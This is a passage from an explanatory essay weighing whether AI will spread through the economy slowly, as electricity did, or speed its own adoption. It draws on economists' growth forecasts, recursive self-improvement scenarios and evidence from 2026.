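On this view, AI can keep progressing rapidly while its effects arrive slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. That is consistent, but it means only evidence from workplaces can count for or against it.

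The trading firm Citadel Securities made a similar argument in a February 2026 note, saying that AI may help to improve AI, but that does not make companies adopt it at a compounding rate. The firm said adoption has historically followed an S-curve, slowing as integration gets expensive, regulators step in and the remaining uses become less profitable. However, an S-curve implies only that growth will eventually level off, and early data cannot show how high adoption will get.

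*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a post on the economics blog Offsetting Behaviour, quotes the note and agrees that old institutions are slow, but asks why new firms would wait for them. Suppose five firms in an industry of 100 have rebuilt their work around AI and together make 2% of its sales. If they double their share every year, they will make 64% of sales after five years, even if none of the other 95 changes anything. A survey that counts firms would still show that only 5% had reorganised.

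Electricity spread first to new factories in new places. AI could also spread through new companies replacing old ones, and this could happen faster because a software company needs far fewer buildings and machines than a factory did. Replacement is unlikely to be faster in hospitals or air traffic control, where newcomers need a licence.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas limit their claim to growth in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities has begun, but expect it to affect GDP with "long and variable lags". They think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be a great change, since growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years. Multiplying income by ten over the same period would take growth of 16.6% a year.

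Moll and Imas don't claim that economic theory forbids faster growth. A textbook model will produce an explosion, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour that normally limits the return on investment. But for this to happen soon, they argue, five things must hold together:

- automation must be fast and reach the whole economy;
- people must continue to spend heavily on whatever firms automate;
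- someone must buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain;
- AI must automate research and so speed up technology itself.

Only the first of these is about diffusion. Moll and Imas could be right about growth even if AI spread faster than any earlier technology. They have also bet money on a looser version of the claim, that growth in American GDP per head will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

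The second condition resembles what the economist Charles Jones calls "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he notes that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Suppose every step of a job is necessary, and AI does 30% of the work instantly and for free. The same people then finish the job in 70% of the time, so output rises by 43%. Spread over ten years, that gain adds about 3.6% a year to output, with no further boost to growth afterwards. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog that summarises Jones's article, concludes from it that AI's effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two.

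### How AI could speed its own adoption

All these arguments assume that organisations must do the work of adapting to a new technology. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, and computers could not rewrite a firm's procedures. An AI system that can read a firm's files, operate its existing software and write the missing code to connect its programs could do part of the reorganising itself.

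Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with a version of this point. In the past, skilled workers worked out how to use new technologies in new settings, so countries with more of these workers adopted faster. If AI can do this work, the supply of expertise no longer depends on how many people a country has educated. Complementary reorganisation and improvement during diffusion would then no longer be separate criteria, because each better model would also shorten the reorganisation.

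If this is right, the history of electricity fails as a guide to AI's effect on productivity, as it does for first use, because the cause of electricity's delay would be absent.

Other people base their case on AI improving its successors. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people within about two years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations in which growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. The 43% in the example above is a single gain, but in such models the extra output is invested in more machines, which do more of the work and so produce more output to invest.

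Advocates of fast growth also cite history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the researcher Tamay Besiroglu points out that the economy grows much faster now than before the industrial revolution, and that farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers. Poorer countries have also reached double-digit growth many times while catching up with richer ones. These cases show that such growth is possible. But a country that is catching up can buy machines and copy methods that already exist elsewhere, while AI would have to create new ones. The shift from foraging to farming is also a poor guide to what could happen within a decade.

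*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI's impact may be gradual at first, but argues that it is a mistake to conclude from this that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is a fair point, since the early part of a curve shows little about the rest of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement does not remove the obstacles that matter, because those lie outside the AI system. Even if a model designs a better model, someone still has to persuade a hospital to buy it. But they admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

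In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, the economist Tim Harford (2025) recalls that engineers in the 1960s were already using computers to design better computers, while education was expanding quickly. An economist of the time could have forecast that growth was about to double, but American growth slumped after 1970. This precedent is evidence against the idea that any feedback of this kind must speed up growth. But people still did most of the designing in the 1960s, so we can't infer from it what happens when machines do nearly all of it.

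Each side may be right about some obstacles. AI can plausibly clean up a firm's data, connect its programs and draft new procedures. But it cannot remove the need for a licence, and Utah's second stage lasts eight weeks regardless of how good the model is.

### Evidence from 2026

There is little public evidence on AI self-improvement. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* recounts a conversation in Davos in which Amodei confirmed that AI had written essentially all of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product. Carollo and colleagues note that models are improving steadily, by some measures at an accelerating rate, and that AI coding tools are already speeding up AI research. More chips and researchers could also explain faster progress.

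In his answer, Amodei did not say how much work people still did. Suppose a person has to steer nine in ten code changes. If steering a change takes as long as writing it, AI saves only the time needed to write the tenth, and the same staff produce 11% more. If steering takes a quarter of the time, they produce about 4.4 times as much. A report that AI wrote a product is therefore weak evidence of faster research unless it includes the hours people spent on the product.

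Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes tests of whether AI has broken with the pattern of earlier technologies. One is whether systems materially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight. Amodei's account of Claude Cowork does not meet this test, because AI can write a product's code while people still decide what to build and check the result. Another test is whether computing power, energy and data still limit AI. The price of memory chips and the strain on electricity grids suggest that they do. A third test is whether law and labour markets adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Utah's regulators were still in control in late 2026.

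The two sides interpret the same evidence about diffusion differently. A speaker in an Epoch AI discussion said that AI was spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks did not seem to exist in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that making a capability available is not the same as people using it. They mention that OpenAI now sends its own engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. This fits the view that integration still needs people, although AI companies could also be using the work to learn how to automate it.

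Forecasts of AI's economic effect still vary very widely. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Bank of America consider AI more powerful than electricity or the internet and think the eventual productivity boom could be ten times the gain visible in the economy now, which they estimate at 0.1%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to produce three scenarios for 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI takes over work and how disruptive that is, both of which are disputed.

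A forecaster could test the argument that AI integrates itself by comparing how long it takes firms to redesign their work around AI if they start in 2027 with how long it took similar firms that started in 2025. If the argument is right, the later firms should need fewer months and fewer outside engineers, and the gap should widen with each generation of models. If organisations set the pace, as they did with electric motors, both groups should take about the same time.
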